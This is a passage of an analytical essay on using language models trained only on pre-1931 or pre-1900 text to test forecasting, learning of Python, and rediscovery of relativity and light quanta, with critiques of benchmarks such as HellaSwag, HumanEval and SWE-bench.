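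But each improvement chosen on the same questions may fit their peculiarities, which can raise the developer's score without any gain in forecasting. FutureSearch acknowledges this and treats live tournaments as the final test. That order seems right, since a live test can check whether the version chosen by replay works. When the article appeared, its bot ranked first among 163 in the summer tournament, which suggests that its gains did not come only from overfitting.

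### Recent cutoffs and old ones

A strong modern model can show how a good forecaster uses evidence. It can search for documents, read them, detect that a strike began two days too early, and combine several considerations into a probability. The vintage models built so far are probably too weak to do this well. Recent questions also come with market prices and large news archives, which are much harder to find for 1930.

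The time since a modern model's cutoff limits how far ahead anyone can test it. GPT-6 Astra's training data extends to April 2026, so in December 2026 its longest forecast with a known outcome covers about eight months. Most of the benchmark questions cover less. Many are about whether a familiar kind of figure will be slightly higher or a scheduled event will happen on time, and answering them is close to interpolation. A model with a 1930 cutoff can be tested on questions about 1931 or 1980, including some about institutions that did not exist when its training text ended.

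Questions for vintage models also stay usable. FutureSearch has to build new question sets as developers train on later text, but questions about the 1930s will still work in 2036 for a model with a 1930 cutoff and no later text in its training data.

Model families with yearly cutoffs could combine some of these advantages. FABench's software can generate questions for any past date covered by its news archive, which draws on a collection that began in 2016. A tester could give a model with a 2017 cutoff the news up to July 2018 and ask about events as late as 2026. The model would be weaker than GPT-6 Astra, but its forecasts could cover eight years instead of eight months.

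## Learning tasks that did not exist before the cutoff

Researchers can also use a vintage model to test generalization without asking it to predict anything. They can show it something invented after its cutoff, such as a programming language, and see whether it learns to use it. Python dates from 1991 and the first electronic computers from around 1940, so a model whose training text ends in 1930 should have had no practice with programming, even if the text includes a few misdated pages.

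The third condition, that the question must not give away the answer, needs some adjustment here. Nobody could work out the rules of Python without seeing any Python, so the tester has to put part of the answer in the prompt. The important measure is how much the correct program differs from the examples in the prompt.

### Talkie's attempts at Python

Levine and colleagues ran this test with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems from OpenAI. Each problem consists of the first line of a Python function and an English description of what it should do. Test cases check the code the model writes. The prompt also contained several other randomly chosen Python functions for the model to learn from. There can't have been many, since talkie can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, according to the model page *talkie 1930 13b base hf*.

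The experiment compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained on text from before 1931 and the other on text from the web. Training compute ranged from roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations (single additions or multiplications) across the pairs. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues show the scores only in a chart whose axis stops at 25%, so even the best modern model apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems, although the modern models' training text included code. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

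One of these small changes solved a cipher problem. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If *x* is a letter's position, counting "a" as 0 and "z" as 25, and *y* is the position of the encoded letter, then

$$y = (x + 5) \bmod 26, \qquad x = (y - 5) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter "y", at position 24, becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is "d". Talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign, which is correct.

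Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, because many books from before 1931 discuss ciphers or explain that subtraction undoes addition. If so, talkie combined an old idea with a notation that was new to it, which is a small but real generalization.

But a simpler explanation is that the model produced the decoder by chance. The line it copied has three plus or minus signs, and reversing the first one gives the decoder. A model that copied the line and reversed one sign at random would be right a third of the time. Even if it did this in only one attempt in ten, it would have about a 97% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

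Talkie also benefited from a Python convention that it could hardly have picked up from a few examples. Decoding "d" means taking the remainder of 3 − 5 = −2 when divided by 26, which Python gives as 24. In C the remainder would be −2, and the same edit would fail on the first five letters of the alphabet.

A slightly harder problem would distinguish between the two explanations. If a function doubles a number and then adds 3, its inverse has to subtract 3 and then halve the result, and changing a single sign would not produce that.

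### What one success in 100 attempts can show

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving the problem by this measure, and one that succeeds on 0.1% still has about a 10% chance. A model can therefore be credited with solving a problem that it almost always gets wrong. It also does not need to identify its one correct program among 99 incorrect ones, because the test cases are used to find it.

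The measure is reasonable for comparing very weak models. With one attempt each, most of the vintage models would probably have scored close to zero, and the improvement with scale would not have shown. The measure also rules out success by random typing, since typing 12 characters at random would practically never produce even a line as short as "return a + b".

Random typing is the wrong comparison for a model that has several working programs in its prompt. A better one would be a simple program that copies functions from the prompt and makes small random edits. Another could rerun the test with the English descriptions swapped between problems. If talkie solved nearly as many problems with the wrong descriptions, it would be reusing the examples without understanding the task. Levine and colleagues report neither comparison, so their result is good evidence that vintage models can pick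 up some of Python's form from a prompt, but only weak evidence that they can work out what a new program should do.

### Training on many examples

Unlike examples in a prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and it can use far more examples. In *talkie-1930-coder*, Hugging Face user ricdomolm fine-tuned the talkie base model on 100,000 records of a software agent reading files, running commands and editing code to fix a bug. Over five runs, the resulting model solved an average of 20 of 446 tasks (4.48%) from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that OpenAI has stopped using.

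That task is much harder than HumanEval, and a model with no computers in its original training text can now sometimes do it. ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder* reports that talkie's modern twin, which went through the same fine-tuning, fixed 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%. The vintage model fixed between 16 and 23 tasks in each of its five runs. With so few runs, the gap of about six tasks could easily be due to chance.

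Old books may prepare a model for programming almost as well as the web does, or both models may have learned nearly everything they needed from the 100,000 fine-tuning records, so that their earlier training hardly mattered. Either explanation would fit the result. One could check by giving the same fine-tuning to a model with the same design but random initial parameters. If that model fixed nothing, the old books must have contributed something.

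This test differs from the HumanEval one because the model receives much more new material. For an earlier project, *mini-coder*, 400,000 such records came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's records were of similar length, it trained on about 1.4 billion tokens, compared with the 2,048 that fit in a prompt. A larger modern model, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, produced the records for *mini-coder*. If a modern model also produced talkie's, talkie learned by imitating that model. After fine-tuning, talkie is no longer a vintage model for programming. Its score is still useful as a measure of how well old text prepares a model for later learning, but it does not measure how far the model can get by itself.

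Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, separate the two kinds of learning more cleanly by leaving a concept out of the training data instead of a century of text. They trained small models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two to four single-digit numbers. Zero was never one of those numbers, nor the whole answer, but it did appear as the last digit of answers such as 10, so the models had practice writing the symbol. The models were then tested on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

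The models failed this test, including those with 124 million parameters that had first been trained on English text. They did much better after further training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero. The models trained on English first needed about half as many of these examples as the others. When Zeng and colleagues left out a different digit instead, the models had no such trouble, so the difficulty is specific to zero.

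To keep arithmetic out of the English text, the researchers removed documents with mathematical symbols. But they kept many documents by converting figures into words, so "100%" became "one hundred percent". The text could still contain the word "zero" and sentences that show what it means. Some of the advantage of learning English first may come from such sentences rather than from a general ability gained from language. The models are also tiny, and a larger one might not need the extra examples.

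### What the modern twin controls for

Talkie's modern twin learned from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. If both models fail a task, the task is probably too hard for models of this size. If only talkie fails, the cause is more likely its training text.

In the documentation for their code, talkie-lm, the developers warn that the two collections differ in subject as well as date. The old text also has scanning errors, which web pages don't. The comparison is even less direct for programming, because the modern twin has read code. Its lead on HumanEval mostly reflects experience with Python and is weak evidence of which model learns faster from examples.

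A more suitable control would be a model trained on modern text with all code and discussion of computing removed. This filtering could discard much of the text. Zeng and colleagues had 45.1% of their documents left after removing mathematical symbols and other unsuitable material.

Talkie scored about as well as its twin on tests of language understanding and basic numeracy, but clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions concern things that nobody knew in 1930. When Levine and colleagues left these out, the gap roughly halved. About half of the apparent weakness therefore came from these questions, and the rest could come from scanning errors, differences in subject matter, or questions in unfamiliar English.

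### Older prose

The HellaSwag experiment by Luo and colleagues isolates the last of these. Claude rewrote everyday scenes in older prose, so "baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Luo and colleagues kept 5,362 of the full test's 10,042 items, those on fairly timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. The rewritten set has 2,048 items.

| Model | All items | Timeless subjects | Rewritten in older prose |
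|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie-1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, leads TypewriterLM by 12 percentage points on timeless subjects in modern English, but by only 1.2 points in older prose. Most of the larger gap seems to come from TypewriterLM's difficulty with an unfamiliar style rather than from weaker common sense.

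Claude may have made some items easier or harder as it rewrote them, and the rewritten set is smaller than the original. Neither problem would easily explain why the modern models got worse while two of the three vintage models got significantly better. Talkie's small gain was not significant, perhaps because its training text runs to 1930 and its English is closer to modern English.

HumanEval's descriptions are in modern technical English. The cipher problem, for instance, describes a function that "takes as input string encoded with encode_shift function". Even a reader in 1930 who understood ciphers well would have found this hard to follow. Rewriting the 164 descriptions in the style of a 1920s textbook would take little effort, and any rise in talkie's score would show how much of its difficulty was with the English.

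Weak instruction training can similarly hide an ability. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the instruction-trained version of talkie struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, apparently because they were too complex for it. But it did better than GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given context. This model probably has trouble with the form of some questions as well as their content. The HumanEval test avoids this problem by using base models.

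### How small talkie is

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six operations per parameter for each token. For talkie, this gives

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, which is about 1,900 times talkie's total. TypewriterLM used about 6 × 10²¹, less than a third of talkie's total. The vintage models also learned less from this compute because their training text was noisy. Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but scores only one point higher on the original HellaSwag.

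At this size, a failure is almost no evidence about whether a model can learn new tasks from a few examples. Suppose that, with all these handicaps, a model with this ability would pass a given test 5% of the time and a model without it would pass 1% of the time. A failure is then 95% likely with the ability and 99% likely without it, so it hardly favours either possibility. A success would favour the ability by 5 to 1. In the first section's example, where a model with the ability passed half the time, a failure counted against the ability by about 2 to 1.

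A trend across several model sizes is more useful than any single score, because the wording of the questions and the scanning errors stay about the same as the models grow. The vintage models' slow improvement at Python is therefore more informative than their low scores, unless the larger models are only copying and editing the examples more reliably.

The amount of old text available limits how far anyone can follow the trend. Levine and colleagues expect to be able to collect about a trillion tokens. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on that much text would take 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times talkie's total. Their chart already covers about a thousandfold range, so such a model would extend it by a little more than a third of its length on a logarithmic scale.

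## Rediscovering later scientific theories

Talkie could learn a little Python only because the prompt contained some. A test of scientific discovery is harder because the model has to work out a theory from what people knew before anyone had proposed it.

The best-known version of this test comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the Indian Institute of Science on February 17, 2026, a moderator asked him what an AI system would have to do before he called it artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities that humans have. According to *FIRESIDE CHAT*, the institute's transcript of the event, Hassabis suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems clearly couldn't do this and that success was probably a few years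 away. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he proposed the same "Einstein Test" at a summit in New Delhi that week. He has also described a version in which a system with a cutoff of 1901 would have to come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a slightly different proposal, in which an AI system is given a curated set of the knowledge that preceded a breakthrough and asked to solve the problems that led to it. This is much easier than the test Hassabis describes, because people identified those problems as the important ones only after someone had solved them.

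The programmer Simon Willison notes that Levine and colleagues also quote Hassabis's question. But their own model can't be used for this test, because by 1930 relativity had been in the newspapers for more than a decade.

### How much was already in print

Special relativity rests on two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed in a straight line, and light in a vacuum has the same speed for all of them. Most physicists of the 1880s believed that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, so they expected its measured speed to depend on Earth's speed through the ether. Michelson and Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and didn't find it. Many physicists still believed in the ether. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, which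 would cancel the expected effect.

Lorentz also needed a separate time variable for moving objects. In modern notation, the version he published in 1904 is

$$t' = \frac{t - \dfrac{v}{c^2}\,x}{\sqrt{1 - \dfrac{v^2}{c^2}}}$$

where *x* and *t* are the position and time of an event, *v* is the speed of the moving object and *c* is the speed of light. Joseph Larmor had come close to this in his book *Aether and Matter* in 1900, and in 1904 Henri Poincaré gave a lecture that listed the principle of relativity among the general principles of physics. Einstein's paper of 1905 contains the same formula. What he added, as Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, explains, was to derive it from the two postulates and to treat *t′* as real time, where Poincaré had spoken of "fictitious time".

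A model with a cutoff at the end of 1904 could reproduce the best-known equation of special relativity from its training text. With a cutoff of 1901, that text might still include Larmor's version.

General relativity extends special relativity to acceleration and gravity. It starts from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, because the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Zahavy notes that Newton confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand and Eötvös later to one in a billion. A person in a closed lift therefore can't tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein published this equivalence principle in a review article in 1907. In 1911 he used it to calculate that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

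Astronomers also already knew of an anomaly for the new theory to explain. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers were so confident in Newton's theory that some looked for an unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for the difference.

The difficulty of the test therefore depends a lot on the exact year:

| Cutoff (end of year) | Already in print | Main steps still missing |
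|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Michelson and Morley's result, Lorentz's contraction, Larmor's near-version of the formula | The two postulates as a starting point, and time that differs between observers |
| 1904 | Lorentz's formula, Poincaré's principle of relativity | Giving up the ether and universal time |
| 1906 | Special relativity | The equivalence principle, then everything below |
| 1911 | The equivalence principle, four-dimensional spacetime, a first figure for the bending of light | Gravity as curved spacetime, and the equations for it |
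| 1913 | A theory of curved spacetime by Einstein and Marcel Grossmann | The correct equations |

A 1911 cutoff is ambiguous because Einstein's paper on the bending of light appeared in the second half of that year. Einstein wrote in German, so an English-only model with that cutoff would have been trained on much less text about his progress than the date suggests, and its success would be more impressive.

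### What would count as passing

A phrase that resembles general relativity would be poor evidence that a model had rediscovered the theory. In an 1876 paper, the English mathematician William Clifford suggested that the motion of matter is really a change in the curvature of space, and a model that wrote something similar could be repeating him. Stating the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907, would be better evidence if the model's training text ended in 1906, but a model with a 1911 cutoff could be recalling it.

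Numerical predictions are harder to produce by accident. If *M* is the Sun's mass, *R* its radius and *G* the constant in Newton's law of gravity, the predicted bending of light at the Sun's edge is

$$\delta_{1911} = \frac{2GM}{c^2R} \approx 0.87'' \qquad \delta_{1915} = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75''$$

Einstein's 1911 figure was slightly lower because he used different values for the constants. The smaller figure predates relativity, since Johann Soldner published almost the same number in 1804 by treating light as particles that fall like any other matter. The larger figure appears in no text from before November 1915, so it can't have been in the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff. But it is twice the smaller one, and a model that makes algebra errors will sometimes double a result by mistake.

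For Mercury, general relativity predicts an extra rotation per orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* measures how far the orbit is from a circle. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. It looks like an ideal test, except that a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published the same formula in 1898. He derived it from a theory of gravity that physicists later rejected. And since the figure of 43 was already known, a model could also adjust a formula until it came out right.

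To pass convincingly, a model would have to derive the numbers for both Mercury and light from a single set of equations with no adjustable constants. Gerber's theory gives the wrong answer for light, and Soldner's calculation doesn't explain Mercury. A tester could also accept a partial pass, such as a model with a 1906 cutoff proposing the equivalence principle, as long as they have searched the corpus for earlier statements of it.

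### GPT-1900's training

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running such a test. *Nature* reported on his project and similar ones in September 2026. Two Chinese articles relay the details: 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, and 网易 (2026), *Nature：AI重生到1900，这一世抢先爱因斯坦提出光量子*, on the web portal NetEase.

Hla named the project Machina Mirabilis after 1905, the "miracle year" when Einstein published his papers on light quanta and special relativity. According to 网易, he trained the 3.3-billion-parameter GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1900. He then trained it further on about 290 million tokens from more than 2,600 historical physics books, journals and other scientific works, including Newton's *Opticks* and writings by Maxwell and Faraday.

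To prevent leaks, Hla removed every document that mentioned Einstein, quantum mechanics or relativity, along with modern forewords and footnotes. This kind of filter can also remove useful old material. Maxwell's *Matter and Motion* (1876) has a passage headed "Relativity of Dynamical Knowledge", which describes progress in mechanics as the gradual development of a doctrine of relativity. If the filter matched the word "relativity" alone, it would have removed this discussion of relative motion, which is relevant background for rediscovering Einstein's theory.

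For instruction training, Hla used questions and answers that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3 Haiku had generated. He then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Modern models scored its answers, and the training made it more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

The page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes the task. Given evidence for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay, the model must reason about why its nineteenth-century physics fails to explain it. The method is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm. If a model with parameters θ gives an answer *y* to a question *q*, and the judge's score is *r*, then in its usual form each step changes the parameters by

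$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid q)$$

where *b* is a baseline, such as the average score so far. An answer that scores above the baseline becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

The v6 model reached a physics score of 0.58, and a later version, v11, scored higher. Hla kept the v6 checkpoint from step 385 of training, when its evaluation score peaked. Scores fluctuate from step to step, so choosing the highest one probably overstates the model's performance slightly.

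Version 6 also appears to have started from the standard base model, whose training data included some later text. Results from the stricter line that mhla describes, which was trained with five passes through the cleaned physics texts, would be much better evidence.

### The answer about light

The most promising answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Below a certain frequency, even bright light releases no electrons. Above it, brighter light releases more electrons, but only a higher frequency gives each electron more energy. This is odd if light is a continuous wave, since a brighter wave carries more energy and should release faster electrons.

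Einstein's explanation was that light transfers its energy in separate portions, each proportional to the frequency ν. An electron absorbs one portion, uses an amount *W* to escape from the metal and keeps the rest:

$$K_{\max} = h\nu - W$$

Here *h* is Planck's constant. In sodium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts (a unit of energy). A portion of violet light carries about 3.1, so the fastest electrons leave with about 0.8. A portion of deep red light carries about 1.8, which isn't enough to release an electron, however many portions arrive.

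According to 张, GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. 网易 reports a similar answer, that light may consist of many separate parts with different frequencies. Hla called this a flash of intuition. But he also said that the model was far from rediscovering light quanta, that it failed most of the physics tasks, and that its best answers might be just plausible phrases strung together.

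His doubts seem right. The answer omits that the energy of each part depends on its frequency, and without that it can't explain why red light fails. Everything in the answer also has older sources. Newton's *Opticks*, which was in the training text, suggests that light consists of small bodies, and its prism experiments show that white light is a mixture of different colours. A physicist of 1890 would have described those colours as parts with different frequencies. The answer could therefore be either a first step towards Einstein's theory or a restatement of Newton's ideas in later vocabulary.

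Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell. Suppose a judge gives 1 to any answer that mentions separate portions of energy and 0 to all others, and the model mentions them in 1% of its answers. With a baseline of 0.01, each answer that mentions them gets a push of +0.99 and every other answer a push of −0.01. After enough training steps, the phrase will appear in most answers, whether or not the model can use it to explain anything. Hla's judges presumably used more sensible criteria, but any preference for ideas that later proved right would have the same effect. Talkie's judge could also have such a preference.

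A base model without further training is likely to err in the other direction. Nearly everything written about light in 1900 mentions waves and the ether, so the model will most likely answer a question about light in those terms. A tester who wants a different answer has to steer the model away from its corpus, and may add hindsight each time.

The failures are weak evidence too, because GPT-1900 is so small. A sibling model, *GPT-1905*, has the same number of parameters and a cutoff just before Einstein's papers, so its training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron. Giving both models the same prompts might show how much those five extra years help. However, GPT-1905 was trained on about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as GPT-1900, so part of any improvement could come from having more text.

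### Hindsight in the prompts

Hla's prompt for the photoelectric effect listed the key observations and the classical assumptions of the time. As 网易 points out, the model only had to find which assumption might be wrong and suggest an alternative. Einstein had to work out for himself which observations and assumptions mattered.

Some of the observations in the prompts were too recent for a model with a 1900 cutoff. Philipp Lenard published the finding that brighter light does not produce faster electrons in 1902. Einstein later predicted the exact relation between frequency and energy, and Robert Millikan confirmed it only in the following decade. Telling the model that higher frequencies give electrons more energy therefore gives it information that nobody had in 1900. For general relativity, Hla supplied the thought experiment about the lift, which contains most of the equivalence principle.

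A made-up calculation shows how much such help can matter. Suppose that physics in 1900 had 20 unexplained results, and that a physicist could doubt any of 10 assumptions behind each one. A random guess would pick the right result and the right assumption once in 200 attempts. If the prompt names the result and lists four assumptions, a random guess is right once in four. For a model with real ability that succeeds half the time, success would favour ability over luck by

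$$\frac{0.5}{1/200} = 100 \text{ to } 1 \qquad \text{without the prompt, and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{1/4} = 2 \text{ to } 1 \qquad \text{with it}$$

The third of the four conditions, that the question must not give away the answer, is therefore partly a matter of degree. Without any hints, a weak model would probably never produce anything about light quanta, and the tester would learn nothing. The tester could start with a bare question, such as what the main problems in optics are, and add hints one at a time. The result would be the number of hints the model needed.

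A second problem is that every question in such a set comes from a successful revolution. A model could do well just by declaring the old theory wrong, which is what the contradiction training rewards. Testers should include cases in which a good physicist would have kept the old theory. In 1903 René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing it before others showed that it didn't exist. A model prompted with N-rays should doubt the observation. The steady heat given off by radium, in contrast, was real. It led a few scientists to question the conservation of energy, but the mistaken assumption was that atoms never change. If a model rejected the conservation of energy as readily as it rejected the theory that light is continuous, its success with light would mean little.

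### Zahavy's argument about abduction

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that better prompts and cleaner data would not be enough. His January 2026 paper uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's classification of reasoning, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. In deduction, we know the rule (all the beans in this bag are white) and the case (these beans are from this bag), so it must be true that these beans are white. In induction, we draw many beans from the bag, find that they are white and infer the rule, which may be false. In abduction, we find some white beans on the table, know that the bag contains only white ones, and guess, perhaps wrongly, that the beans came from it.

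Applied to general relativity, Zahavy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory fitted almost everything and Mercury was the only known anomaly.
2. He could not have deduced its axioms, because axioms are what deductions start from.
3. He must therefore have used abduction, and he did so by imagining physical experiences such as falling.
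4. Language models learn from text and have no such experiences to draw on.
5. They are therefore "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are quickly getting better at deduction. According to The Decoder, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He also accepts that models can do the kind of abduction a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease, which is choosing among existing explanations. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. As a remedy, he proposes training on physically consistent simulated worlds.

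Zahavy is interested in the jump to the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907, four years before Hassabis's cutoff. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore pass Hassabis's test without making that jump, mostly by doing the kind of mathematical work that Zahavy thinks models may manage. Testing Zahavy's claim requires a cutoff of 1906 or earlier.

The premise that Einstein had too little data is fairly strong for general relativity, although he had one very precise regularity, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Even if discovery is data compression, that equality gives little reason to prefer a theory as complicated as general relativity. A theory with one kind of mass is simpler in that respect than a theory with two that happen to be equal, but Newton's theory can include the equality as an extra assumption that adds almost no complexity.

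Most of the replies address the claim that abduction needs imagined physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise two of them in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by starting from special relativity and quantum field theory, assuming that a massless particle of a certain type carries gravity, and largely deducing the rest. This shows that the theory doesn't depend on imagining a falling man. It is weaker evidence about what a model trained on text up to 1911 could do, because quantum field theory didn't exist until the late 1920s and Feynman knew what equations he was aiming for.

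Farmer concedes in reply that most scientific abduction may need physical interaction, except for recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it identifies inertial mass with gravitational mass. A model could in principle find such an identity in books or diagrams. Nineteenth-century mechanics textbooks discuss both kinds of mass, often within a few pages of each other, so a vintage model's training data would at least contain the relevant material.

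### Planck's quanta and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda's own paper, from August 2026, offers a counterexample to embodiment and then a different reason why language models can't make the jump. The counterexample is Max Planck's work of 1900 on blackbody radiation, the light and heat that an ideal black object gives off at a given temperature. In classical physics, every possible vibration of the radiation has the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. There are more and more possible vibrations at higher frequencies, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck assumed that energy is exchanged only in units of *h*ν, which changes the average to

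$$\bar{E} = \frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}$$

When *h*ν is ten times *kT*, the average energy per oscillator is about 1/2,200 of the classical value, so the high frequencies contribute very little and the total energy is finite. Planck derived this using a method of counting arrangements he had reluctantly borrowed from Ludwig Boltzmann. The derivation doesn't require a thought experiment like Einstein's falling lift.

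This is a good objection to Zahavy's third premise. Balani and Panda go further and say that induction played no part either, because "there was no dataset to compress". The history doesn't support that. Until October 1900 Planck defended an earlier formula by Wilhelm Wien. Then new measurements at long wavelengths showed that it was wrong, and Planck found a replacement that fitted them. In modern notation, the energy at each frequency in the two formulas is

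$$u_{\text{Wien}} = \frac{8\pi h\nu^3}{c^3}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{h\nu/kT}} \qquad u_{\text{Planck}} = \frac{8\pi h\nu^3}{c^3}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}$$

Planck's radiation formula differs from Wien's earlier one by a "−1" in the denominator. Planck found the formula first and introduced energy units two months later to explain why it worked. The infinite total energy predicted by classical physics seems to have mattered little to him at the time, and the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates from 1911.

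So even this famous jump began with fitting a curve, which a program can do. A vintage model given the measurements might well find the "−1", and a tester who counted recovered equations would record a success. It was harder to accept what the formula implied about energy. Balani and Panda note that Planck himself at first treated the energy units as a formal device.

Their positive argument is that people abandon a theory when its errors become too costly, whereas a language model with fixed parameters bears no cost for being wrong and so has no pressure to revise its assumptions. They mean physical cost, and cite Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. They say this makes computing physically costly but does not do the same for holding a false belief, and they think a system capable of abduction needs some mechanism that does. As evidence,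 they cite results in which the entropy of a model's outputs (how spread out its probabilities are) hardly changed as causal tasks got harder, although accuracy fell from 100% to 17%.

I would put little weight on the physical part of this.

Planck's body used no extra energy while he held the wrong theory, and the infinity was a fault in his equations. The theory caused him effort and discomfort, which are different from heat. The point about fixed parameters doesn't apply during training, when errors change the model, or to an agent that runs an experiment and sees it fail. The entropy result suggests that models don't become less certain when they should, which is a weakness for a scientist, but it doesn't show that they can't form a new hypothesis.

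Balani and Panda also describe an objection by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who say that language models have only an "abductive appearance" because their training text already contains the explanations that scientists worked out. This objection clearly applies to a modern model that explains the photoelectric effect, but much less to a vintage model with a clean corpus, because nobody had written the explanation down when its training texts were written. The vintage model could still be copying the general form of older explanations, although a physics student could be doing the same.

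### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

The argument over abduction is mostly about what language models could do in principle. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists who worked out when a test of prediction is valid, and his colleagues ran an experiment on a related question. As 张 describes it, they gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws and looked at whether it would arrive at the law of gravity:

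$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. According to 网易, the model predicted the planets' motion well but could not apply Newton's mechanics to new situations. It came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, so someone who has seen part of an orbit can predict the rest without knowing anything about force or the Sun's mass. Newton's law is needed when the situation changes, for example if the star's mass doubles or the moving object is a cannonball. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares the difference between predicting orbits and knowing Newton's law to the difference between centuries of successful crop breeding and Mendel's discovery of the laws of inheritance.

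The experiment tested induction, which is inferring a general rule from many cases, and the model failed despite having plenty of data. The result is sometimes cited in support of Zahavy, but he thinks language models have mastered induction and lack a different ability. If the result holds more generally, models can find patterns that predict well without finding the simple rule behind them, and they may lack something more basic than he supposes.

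Whether it holds more generally is uncertain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* points out that the main model had only 109 million parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than the largest language models. The researchers also tested some well-known language models. The small model had learned from orbits, not books, whereas Newton could draw on Kepler's laws, Galileo's work on falling bodies and a mathematical tradition. Unlike the small model, a vintage model has a great deal of text about physics and very few measurements.

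Mullainathan's view is more mixed than the orbit experiment might suggest. When an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, he called the result genuine conceptual progress because the solution introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas from the existing literature. This makes it harder to defend a sharp line between deriving consequences and inventing concepts.

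### Choosing among theories

MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas suggests, in 网易's account, that getting a model to produce a statement resembling relativity may not be the hardest part. This fits the results of GPT-1900, which produced one interesting sentence about light but did not build on it. Balani and Panda cite a survey that similarly splits abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them.

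Selection is hard because good ideas are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model writes 1,000 hypotheses, one of which is right. When it reviews them, it accepts the right one 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. On average it will accept 0.9 right hypotheses and about 50 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of those it accepts are right. When a human reader picks out the answer that resembles Einstein's, the reader is making the selection with knowledge of a century of later physics.

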